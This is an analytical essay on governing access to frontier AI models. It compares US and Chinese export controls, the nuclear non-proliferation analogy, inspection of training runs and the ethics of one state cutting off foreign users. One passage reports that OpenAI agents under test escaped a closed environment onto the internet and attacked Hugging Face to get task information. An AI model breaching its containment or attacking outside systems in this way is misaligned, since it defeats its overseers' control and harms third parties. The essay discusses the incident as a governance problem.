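The American rule of January 2025 and the Chinese draft both focus mainly on who obtains the weights, while the June order also controlled who could query the model.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Announcement No. 48, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is controlled** | Weights of advanced closed models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreigners anywhere | Weights, source code and other core technology of large models, plus other AI technologies |
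| **Threshold** | More than 10^26 training operations, with an exemption for closed models behind the best open one | None; the letter named the models | At least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking; separate tests for training data |
| **Remote access** | No new restriction | Licence required | Outside the controls |
| **Open weights** | Exempt | Not addressed; both models were closed | Already public: outside the controls. New release of a restricted model: an export with an automatic licence |
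| **Form of law** | Published regulation; BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and formally removed the entry for weights in November 2026 | Private letter to one company, lifted after 18 days | Draft additions to a public catalogue; registration already compulsory |

A Chinese developer can read the proposed thresholds and object to them before they take effect, which Anthropic could not do in June. The top-ten test still leaves officials much discretion. The Chinese system may also be less open in practice than on paper, since the results of licence applications are not public, according to the Mondaq article.

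### A promise to share

In July 2026 China announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. At the opening of that year's World AI Conference, President Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing. The same month, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best models.

The Commerce Ministry tried to reconcile the two policies in October. It promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that the Organisation's members need to build their AI capacity, share technology and write common rules. It also said China supported poorer countries in developing their own AI.

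Membership would add little for a country that only wants to use Chinese models, because the controls would not restrict anyone's access to APIs or published weights. It could matter more to a government that wants to run an unpublished model on its own servers or get help building a large computing cluster. Those exports could need a licence, which a member might get faster or on easier terms.

The ministry has not said how much easier the terms would be, or whether a member could challenge a refusal. It spoke only of support for exports that members need, which leaves Chinese officials to decide what members need. A government that joins hoping for secure access would still depend on those officials for everything China has not yet published.

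## How well the nuclear precedent fits AI models

Many people who want to control AI take nuclear history as a guide but draw different lessons from it. Some conclude that a dangerous technology needs international inspectors, and others that suppliers can offer access in exchange for restraint. Still others point out that secrecy failed, or that the United States shared the technology to keep control. Each lesson depends on physical and political facts about nuclear technology, only some of which hold for AI models.

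### What people take from the same history

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called for an international AI regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also cited the agency as an example, according to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an agency that would monitor national regulators and align their rules. It also suggests a counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states that regulate AI adequately at home could have the most powerful chips.

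CNAS's *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024) emphasises the bargain over nuclear supply, in which countries let nuclear energy spread while controlling weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The think tank believes countries could share the benefits of AI in a similar way. In *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, Law and Ho (2023) look for lessons in the IAEA's mandate to both promote and control nuclear technology. These tasks can conflict, and Law and Ho cite a study by Fuhrmann that linked civilian nuclear agreements to later weapons programmes.

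Zeeshan Ahmad is more critical of the bargain in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune. He argues that the United States never really shared its expertise: "It was leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction." He is referring to decades of American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme, and he regards the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models as another use of the same power. American rights to veto reprocessing and demand the return of nuclear material support his view. The essay misdates Eisenhower's December 1953 speech to April, but this doesn't affect the argument. Ahmad describes much the same arrangement as CNAS does, but from the customer's side rather than the supplier's.

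Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* observes that knowledge of how to build a nuclear bomb soon escaped, and that even countries of modest means could use it. Yet only nine countries have the bomb today, so it did not spread widely even though secrecy failed.

People also disagree about why so few countries have the bomb. In September 2026 the journal Foreign Affairs published an essay on the nuclear analogy, which the news site Minval Politika carried in Russian. The essay gives institutions less credit than their admirers do. It says South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand outside pressure, and they got the bomb. Inspectors cannot stop a determined state, as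 the essay says, but they can give other governments the evidence they need to apply pressure. Inspection may therefore deserve part of the credit for some of the cases the essay attributes to pressure.

### Counting and copying

Nuclear inspection is possible because a bomb needs material that is hard to make and can be weighed. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A plant's operator declares how much material came in, went out and stayed, and inspectors check those figures against their own measurements. If the records show 40 kilograms and inspectors find 32, the operator has to explain the difference.

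Inspectors can detect the theft of plutonium by checking whether any is missing. This method fails for model weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original intact.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Rob Maness, who once wrote nuclear war plans for the US military, agrees in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that "AI has no plutonium", but he still wants export controls on the most advanced chips and licences for the most capable models.

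Chips are the best thing to count because they are physical objects, developers need a great many of them to train a leading model, and few companies can make them. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By that measure, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese companies have strong incentives to learn to make their own.

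Chips function more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself, because they make the dangerous product and can be reused to make more. Unlike centrifuges, chips are also needed to use the product, though in far smaller numbers. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 2.9 million days to train a model with 10^26 operations, so a developer who wants to finish in 90 days needs about 32,000 of them. A user can load a finished model of 2 trillion parameters onto as few as eight. Chip controls can therefore hold back someone who wants to train a leading model much more than someone who already has the weights.

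In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared the most powerful AI systems to "weaponizable nuclear material". The comparison makes sense as a statement about danger, but for control, a model's weights are more like a bomb design, because a spy can copy them. Stolen weights are also more useful than a stolen design. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after Klaus Fuchs handed over the design, but somebody with stolen weights needs only a few rented computers to run the model.

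A model that stays on its developer's servers is different again. The Portuguese hospital receives answers from it much as a town receives electricity from a power station across the border. The customer holds nothing it could bargain with, whereas India had the used American fuel at Tarapur.

Offering supply in exchange for restraint is a poor strategy for model weights, because the supplier cannot take them back or ration them. It is still possible for chips and hosted models. Ahmad's description of leased expertise fits a hosted model better than it fitted a reactor, because the reactor was on the buyer's own soil.

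Secrecy looks less reliable for model weights than it was for the bomb. After knowledge of how to build the bomb leaked in the 1940s, the difficulty of making fissile material still held most countries back. A leak of weights would leave no comparable barrier. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that it may be impossible to protect weights from well-resourced states without government help. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* recommends studying how states controlled earlier information technologies, or failed to. For published weights, the encryption controls of the 1990s are a closer precedent than anything in nuclear history.

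### Visible buildings and private owners

Nuclear programmes are hard to hide because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. The largest AI data centres are also hard to hide, and Belfield thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Both points favour an inspectorate to monitor the training of very large models.

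But inspectors can tell little from the outside of a data centre about what the chips inside are doing. They may be training a model, answering a hospital's questions or recommending videos. Inspectors would routinely have to judge the owner's intentions. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants turned against an inspection treaty in 1946 because of the same difficulty. A small installation that runs published weights looks like any other server room, so visibility helps much less with controlling how people use a model.

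Nuclear weapons and AI models also differ in who owns them. Governments built the first bombs and still own all nuclear weapons, while companies build nearly all the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two. The US government owned the Manhattan Project, unlike the AI race that the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, has called "Manhattan Project 2".

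In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person's decision can put millions at risk. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Gibbons concludes that goodwill is not enough and that all developers need the same binding rules.

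Daalder asks why companies may own a technology that their own executives compare to nuclear weapons. Nuclear law offers a partial answer, because it allows some private ownership under strict control. No American company may own a nuclear bomb, but companies have been able to own power reactors under licence since 1954. Altman has suggested an AI version of the commission that licenses American nuclear plants. Reactors are a better comparison than bombs for a commercial AI model, because most customers use the model for peaceful purposes.

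Private ownership makes an international agreement harder because a government cannot promise how its companies will behave until it has the power to supervise them. In mid-2026, American oversight of advanced models was still largely voluntary. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Belfield partly allows for this by making national regulators the foundation of his agency. Private ownership therefore delays an inspectorate but does not rule one out. It is a greater obstacle to secrecy, since companies recover the cost of a model by letting as many people as possible use it.

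### Many uses, changing quickly

Horowitz and Kahn stress how widely useful AI is. By their figure, nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, and many countries do without it. Almost every industry can use AI, so withholding it harms many more people who have nothing to do with weapons.

Klyman and Piliero also say that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, while AI does not. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, which they say have no peaceful purpose. They overstate this, since France separates plutonium for civilian reactor fuel, but the line is still clearer than any in AI. In their example, a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

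Wide civilian use also makes advanced AI harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Sweden saved money when it dropped its bomb programme, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose income as well as military strength, and would want a great deal in return. Suppliers of AI also have more to offer, so the bargain could still work, but ordinary users would suffer more whenever it broke down.

A defender of the nuclear model could reply that an AI agency need only oversee the most powerful models, just as the 1946 plan left the less dangerous activities in national hands. But Horowitz and Kahn argue that if open models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, rules for the leading models miss most of the uses that matter. Their argument is stronger for fraudulent emails, which a criminal can write with an old model, than for finding new flaws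 in well-defended software, which may require the latest one.

Nuclear weapons and AI also give their owners different kinds of advantage. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the value of AI depends on how well it performs, as with engines or aircraft carriers. They accept that a future superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting lead, but consider this unproven. Unless that happens, export controls on AI can only delay other countries, and governments need a plan for using that time.

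More than eight years passed between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the IAEA's first inspection. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could download a model as capable as today's most worrying one long before negotiators finished a treaty that took that long. An AI agency would therefore need the power to revise its technical limits without a new treaty. Rapid change is less of a problem for conditional supply, and may even strengthen it, because customers keep wanting the next model.

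### A harm that everyone has seen

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the effects of nuclear weapons clear. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists contrasted those well-understood effects with the risks of AI, which are uncertain and spread across civilian and military life (FAS, 2026). The Foreign Affairs essay argues that without an event comparable to the bombings, politicians will find it hard to win lasting public support for AI oversight.

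The closest candidates so far are the AI escapes of 2026. Gibbons recounts that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face for information that would help with their task. Daalder thinks such incidents show that AI needs nuclear-style control now. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that they probably won't have much political effect by themselves, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not caused large-scale damage.

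The July escape also has no real nuclear counterpart. Guards protect plutonium from thieves and accidents, but OpenAI's agents themselves searched for a weakness in the barriers around them. A nuclear-style agency that looked only for theft and diversion would miss this risk. Gibbons borrows the Pentagon's term "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. He wants developers to make their test environments more secure, and thinks governments may have to delay the release of more capable models.

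Critics of the analogy may overestimate how much a shared disaster leads governments to cooperate. Even after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on international control in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. The American government's first lasting response was to take ownership of the technology and keep it secret. A catastrophe involving AI might equally lead governments to take over their own developers instead of admitting inspectors.

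### What inspectors could check

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory every year under a ban on all nuclear tests, as Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative*. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. They failed to agree, and that August they signed a narrower treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes. An AI agreement would probably also cover only what each side could check.

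The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what a verification system might confirm, including the details of a training run, the safety tests, the evaluation results, the computing power used and the uses of the finished model. The system would have to confirm these without exposing trade secrets or weakening security. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem, but an AI inspector can take away a better training method just by remembering it.

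Inspectors could check several of these things today if the developer cooperated. They could compare a chip maker's sales records with the machines in a data centre, read training logs and interview staff. They could also run their own tests on the model, as American and British government testers already do. The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that auditors with comprehensive access to the major companies could verify an American–Chinese slowdown without futuristic technology.

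Martin and Kelly (2026) are also optimistic in two Just Security articles. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release such AI. The first claim relies heavily on the second, since restraint is much less attractive to a country that cannot tell whether its rival is cheating.

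Rival governments may not allow such access, and a developer could keep a false set of logs. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) therefore proposes that countries install specialised devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre could, for example, repeat a sample of the declared computations and report whether the results matched, without giving inspectors the weights. Engineers would first have to build the devices and persuade both sides to trust them. To enforce limits on training, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also relies on tracking chips and verifying their use.

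Inspectors cannot yet confirm that a developer has no hidden copy of a model, or find out what strangers do with published weights. Detailed rules for AI on mobile devices, especially in weapons, are also politically difficult because armies don't want rivals examining their equipment. Hidden nuclear work is hard to detect too, though less so. In the 1980s the IAEA checked the material that Iraq declared and missed a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency has since gained wider rights of access in many countries, and its inspectors can swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium, whereas copying a file leaves no such residue.

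Maness would accept these limits and write treaties about what other states can observe, such as large amounts of computing power, military deployment and prohibited missions. Klyman and Piliero suggest that states notify each other before large training runs, as an American–Soviet agreement required the two countries to do before dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such notices are easy to give and reveal little, but a state that wanted to cheat could withhold them.

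Who accepts inspection first may matter as much as the technology. Maness thinks the Baruch Plan failed because the leading country would not give up its advantage in exchange for a promise. He doesn't mention that the Soviet Union objected to accepting inspection while the United States still had the bomb. China could likewise object to limits that took effect while American developers were ahead.

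None of these checks would require a supplier to keep serving the hospital in Portugal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined inspections with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, though suppliers have interpreted that promise loosely. An AI agency that carried out inspections but made no such promise would leave out the part of the bargain that mattered most to countries without the technology.

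## Should one country decide who gets access?

Inspectors could check what a developer does, but someone would still have to decide who may use the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made that decision for the whole world. The decision's defenders and critics disagree partly about facts, such as how soon a foreign developer would offer an equivalent model, and partly about what a government owes people outside its borders.

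### The argument for the home state

The argument for leaving the decision to the developer's own government has five premises:

1. Some AI models could help people do serious harm in many countries.
2. Only the developer's home state can compel it to withdraw a model.
3. The home state can act within hours.
4. Its officials answer to voters, legislators and judges.
5. A delay of even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

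If all five are true, the argument goes, the home state should decide who gets access.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), critics of the June order, concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that a model like Mythos 5 could give attackers real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

The home state also has a power over the developer that other states lack, at least for a closed model. Portugal could ban Fable 5 at home, but it could not make Anthropic withdraw the model from Brazil. This doesn't mean the US government should decide alone. It could enforce decisions made jointly with others, just as a bailiff may be the only person who can lawfully evict a tenant but acts on a judge's decision.

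A committee of governments would be unlikely to have stopped both models in one evening. But an emergency justifies only the power to act first and give reasons soon afterwards, which is narrower than the power the department used.

Officials look more accountable when the alternative is to leave everything to companies. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems. A commentary in Just Security welcomed that choice but warned that "relief is not the same as security". A company can change its policy at any time, whereas Congress can at least question officials, as it questioned Kessler at a hearing in July, although nobody there represented patients in Portugal.

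*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the premise about time for defenders. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that dual-use technology should spread freely when it mainly helps defenders, but not when it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They count attacks on power grids and water systems among the dangerous uses. Operators of these systems often leave known flaws unrepaired for years, because the equipment must run continuously or the software's maker no longer exists. They write that withholding dangerous AI from attackers is not a permanent solution, but it "gives time for policymakers to increase societal resilience".

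Evidence from Hendrycks and colleagues partly undermines the case for a short delay. A few months will not protect a water company that needs several years to replace its software. The delay helps most where defenders can repair flaws quickly, as web browser makers do, but the researchers consider those systems already less vulnerable.

They also want to keep dangerous AI from a much smaller group than the June order did, namely terrorists and small pariah states. They suggest that developers check customers' identities and relax model safeguards for people with a legitimate need, such as virologists. They reject any attempt by one state to monopolise advanced AI because they expect its rivals to respond with sabotage. Their argument supports screening customers but gives little support to a ban on every foreigner.

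### Those affected and those who decide

The Portuguese hospital could object on democratic grounds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The June order affected the hospital and its patients, who had no influence on it, so by this argument the order lacked democratic legitimacy. Philosophers call the argument's first premise the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include. He also saw that it might extend voting rights across borders, and repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

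The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that kind of consequence. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), he argues that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until someone has made it, so the electorate has to include everyone the decision might affect. For most decisions, that means nearly everyone in the world, voting through representatives.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading of the principle as the only coherent one, but points out that a principle that includes almost everybody can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that the principle's supporters have not properly explained what is wrong with being affected. A baker loses customers when a rival opens across the street, but most people would not give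 the baker a vote on whether the rival may open.

The principle also doesn't give the hospital a right to the model. Suppose the US government had left Fable 5 on sale and a criminal had used it to break into the hospital's records. That decision would have affected the same patients, who would have had no say in it either. Applied consistently, the principle gives foreigners a say in decisions to allow a model as well as decisions to withdraw one.

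Fung and Gray's idea of a voice includes influence weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak before a decision or a duty on officials to review how it will affect outsiders. The Commerce Department could meet such a duty by asking allied health ministries which services depend on a model, and by publishing what it learned once the emergency was over. Goodin's fallback is for a country that won't give outsiders a vote to compensate them under international law. In June, neither the hospital nor any other foreign customer had a claim to such compensation from the US government.

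### The power to cut off at will

Another objection applies even if the United States never sends a similar letter again. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher at Princeton, holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. He calls this domination, and in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) he traces the idea to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* was the relationship between a master and a slave. In an example Pettit has used since the 1990s, a slave with a kind master may do much as he likes, but only while the master allows it, so he has good reason to flatter the master and avoid offending him.

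On this argument, a state is dominated if another state can stop it, at will, from doing something important. The US government can stop foreign hospitals and ministries from using American models, and in June it did so without publishing a reason. The affected states were therefore dominated before the order, and they still were after the department lifted it on 30 June.

A defender of the order could reply that a slave cannot leave, whereas the hospital can change suppliers. That option matters much more for the hospital, which could manage with an open model, than for a cyber-defence agency that needs the latest model. Even if the government lost its power, both customers would still depend on Anthropic, which could withdraw the model for its own reasons.

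Pettit's objection is easier to meet than the all-affected principle, because he objects to power that its holder can use at will. If a government could act only for published reasons, for a limited time and subject to appeal, it would still affect foreigners, but it would have much less power to treat them as it pleased.

Some states also have a stronger claim than others against being dominated by another state. Pettit argues that only states that represent their people can make this claim, and *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges that limit. Portugal has a strong claim on either view. A dictatorship may have no claim of its own on Pettit's view, but its hospital patients did not choose their government, and a ban on the whole country treats them the same as the secret police.

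### A controller with interests of its own

Other governments have reason not to accept the United States as the sole judge of who gets access to advanced AI models, because it has a stake in the outcome, which would disqualify a judge in court. The US government wants American AI companies to win foreign customers, and its armed forces want the same models for their own operations. When it withholds a model from foreigners, other governments can't easily tell whether it is preventing an attack or keeping an advantage.

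Any state able to control a leading model, including China, will have commercial and military interests of its own. A government without an AI industry or a modern army would be more neutral, but it would have little power over a developer and perhaps little ability to assess the danger. Self-interest can also make the US government more careful, because American banks and power stations are among the likely targets of misuse.

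Even so, the suspicion is reasonable, because American policy analysts openly discuss using access to AI for other purposes. Winter-Levy (2024) interviewed dozens of officials, companies and academics for *The AI Export Dilemma*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and found three strategies. Supporters of control would keep the best AI among close allies. Supporters of diffusion would sell it as widely as possible. Supporters of leverage would trade it for concessions such as military bases, votes at the United Nations or better terms of trade. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the same three strategies but calls diffusion "promotion".

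No policy can maximize control, promotion and leverage at once, because each goal calls for a different response to the same sale. Suppose Portugal wants an American model for all its hospitals. A government that cares only about control refuses if it sees any risk that the model will leak. One that cares only about promotion sells at once and promises never to interrupt the service. One that wants leverage asks what Portugal will give in return, and must convince Portugal that it might refuse but will keep its word if they agree. Selling at once with a promise of uninterrupted service gives up the threat of withholding the model, while refusing outright leaves the government with nothing to offer in a bargain.

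The Carnegie Endowment describes what happens when a government pursues one of these aims too far, using mostly chips as its example. Too much control would shut American companies out of foreign markets, and Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping to keep chip-making equipment from China. If the government allowed sales to everyone outside the arms-embargoed countries, smugglers could keep supplying China through third countries, and Washington would give up its bargaining power. Bargaining with everyone would require dozens of negotiations at once, more than the State and Commerce Departments could handle. A single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 took months.

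The AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups, was a compromise among these aims. The think tank wanted to keep the groups but add the whole European Union, including Portugal, to the favoured one. Such a compromise still depends on a guess about how quickly AI will have its effects. According to Winter-Levy, people who favour control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which could make even a short lead decisive. People who favour diffusion often expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and think a lead of a few months will hardly matter.

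### Whether denial creates rivals

Export controls may also be self-defeating. After a cut-off, customers know they can lose their supply, so they look for another supplier, which gives other developers more reason to build what those customers want. The controls soon block less of what their targets want, and the country that imposed them has fewer customers left to influence.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think this happened in June. The day after the order, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could run it on its own machines. A day later, the city of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence.

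That may be true of the advertising, but a company can't develop a leading model overnight, so Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 before Lutnick wrote his letter. The releases are good evidence that suppliers saw an opening, but they only weakly support the claim that the order caused anyone to build something new. Any effect of that kind would show up in later investments.

The two authors also cite OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June order, and low prices could explain much of the increase, since developers there can easily switch to a cheaper model. The figure does show that many customers find these models good enough.

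Chip controls have a longer record. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions pushed China to build cheaper models and its own chips, and that the gap with the United States narrowed. Nobody knows how fast it would have narrowed without the restrictions. One of their own examples suggests that China wanted independence even when it could buy American chips. When the United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its developers from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get.

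Older cases suggest the same thing but don't prove it. Supporters of diffusion told Winter-Levy that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries to grow, and that Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery mainly lost British manufacturers customers. It is therefore plausible that export controls provoke other countries to develop their own industries, but the size of this effect is unknown. A simple model shows how much the effect matters.

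### How long a control is worth keeping

Suppose a control prevents harm worth *H* each month until an equivalent model appears abroad after *L* months. After that, attackers use the equivalent and the control prevents nothing. Meanwhile people who would have used the model lawfully lose *C* each month for as long as the control lasts. If it lasts *T* months, then

net benefit = *H* × (the smaller of *T* and *L*) − *C* × *T*.

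If *C* is greater than *H*, the government should not impose the control. If *H* is greater, each month of the control adds *H* − *C* to the net benefit until the equivalent appears, and each month after that subtracts *C*. The control should therefore lapse after *L* months. If officials keep it indefinitely, the net benefit falls to zero by month *H* × *L* / *C*.

Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so both ends of that range are reasonable values to try for *L*. An 18-day stop, as in June, lasts about 0.6 months, which is about 15 per cent of a four-month window and 8 per cent of a seven-month one. The table sets *C* at 1 and *H*, the harm prevented, at 3. The values of *C* and *H* are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either for Fable 5.

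| Net benefit, in units of one month's lost use | *L* = 4 months | *L* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Control lasts 18 days | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Control lapses when the equivalent appears | 8 | 14 |
| Control lasts a full year | 0 | 9 |
| Equivalent appears a month early, and the control lapses then | 6 | 12 |
| The same, with a lasting loss of customers worth 5 | 1 | 7 |

The last row matters most for short, sudden orders. Customers who leave because they no longer trust American suppliers may not return when the control ends. An 18-day stop gains 1.2, so it would be a net loss if it drove away business worth 5. With these figures, a control would have to last two and a half months to make up for the damage to trust, although a longer one would probably do more damage.

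In June, however, the department lifted the order after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards, rather than waiting for a foreign equivalent. Such a repair changes the effect of provoking rivals, because the American model is then safer while the foreign one may have no safeguards. Each day sooner that the foreign model arrived because of the order would add a day of harm. Suppose the repair would have taken 18 days with or without the order, and *H* is three times *C*. The order then did more harm than good if it hastened a dangerous foreign equivalent by more than 12 days.

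Harm may also be greatest at the start, before defenders have repaired the easiest flaws. If it falls steadily from 3 to zero over the window, the control should end when the harm drops below the value of the lost use, which is two-thirds of the way through, after about 2.7 or 4.7 months. An 18-day stop would then capture about 39 per cent of the possible benefit with the shorter window and 24 per cent with the longer one, rather than 15 and 8 per cent. That would make the case for a brief emergency stop much stronger.

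All these results assume that the control works perfectly against the people it is meant to stop, that the window begins when the control does, and that the foreign equivalent arrives on a single day and serves attackers just as well. They also express security and lost work in the same unit. *H* is an average over what might happen, so a 1 per cent chance each month of a $10 billion attack counts as $100 million a month. Officials would have to guess that chance, and a guess ten times higher would give a different answer.

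The result also depends on whose losses officials count. Suppose the control prevents harm worth 3 units a month, but Americans lose 1 unit and foreigners lose 3. A government that ignores foreign losses counts a gain of 2 units a month, although the world loses 1. Foreigners' lack of a say can therefore lead to a worse decision, even if everyone in Washington is honest and competent.

A sensible control would end as soon as an equivalent model appeared abroad, the developer repaired the safeguards, or the government missed a deadline for proving its case. An order that applies "until further notice" includes none of these conditions.

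### Who else could decide

At least four arrangements could replace an unlimited national power, and each is weak somewhere.

| | Speed | Legitimacy | Enforceability | Resistance to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allied licensing group** | Days or weeks, if members agree on a procedure beforehand | Broader than one state, but excludes most countries | Strong over members' own developers | Fair; members check each other but may protect their own industries |
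| **Multilateral list** | Usually a year or more | Fairly broad, but without China | Weak; each state applies the list itself | Good against one state imposing a listing, poor against one state blocking it |
| **International agency** | Years to create; perhaps days afterwards | Potentially the best | Depends on the developer's home state | Depends on who votes and who has a veto |
| **National control bound by law** | Hours | Good for citizens, poor for foreigners | Strong over home developers | Fair to good, if the evaluator and the courts are independent |

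**An allied licensing group** would let several governments decide together who may receive a model. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a similar group, the Coordinating Committee (CoCom), which kept lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto an exception. But CoCom relied on each member to police its own companies, and in the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

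An AI version would give allies the most influence if the United States needed their consent to keep a ban in force. The United States could impose a ban alone, but it would lapse after a few days unless, say, a majority of the group confirmed it. Portugal would then have a vote, or at least take part in the discussions, but India and Brazil would not. A Chinese developer could ignore the group.

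**The Wassenaar Arrangement** already gives about forty states a shared list of dual-use and military items to control. Its members include Russia but not China. They add items by consensus, but each decides on its own export licences. SIPRI suggests adding sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or European Union lists. It also warns that authorities may need digital forensics even to detect an illegal transfer of software.

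Consensus prevents one state from imposing its priorities on other members, but it also lets Russia block a control aimed at Russian hackers. A control list adopted by consensus could define which models are controlled, so that exporters in Lisbon and San Francisco follow the same definition, but it would be too slow to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak.

**An international agency** could come closest to satisfying Goodin, since every country could have a representative. But it couldn't enforce its decisions without the cooperation of the developer's home state. If the agency ordered Anthropic to restore the hospital's service and the Commerce Department forbade it, the company would obey the department. The comparison with the IAEA also suggests that several generations of models would be released before such an agency was founded. An agency that only reviewed national decisions would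 be easier to create. It could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a finding on whether the danger justified the order. A finding that it did not would embarrass a government that had acted for commercial reasons.

**National control bound by law** leaves the decision with the US government but limits how officials can make it. Rasser (2026) sets out the most detailed version in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Congress would create an independent agency to review leading models during the 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check the reported danger and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published or filed a written finding, based on independent validation, within 30 days. Courts could review the result, and the government would carry the burden of proof.

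The remedy would depend on how serious the danger was. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might only have to fix the fault and monitor use. A model that helped moderately with misuse could stay available, but to fewer customers and with closer logging. Only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. Under these rules, the Amazon report would probably have led to a fix if Anthropic's account of it was right, or to a temporary restriction if Sacks's account was right.

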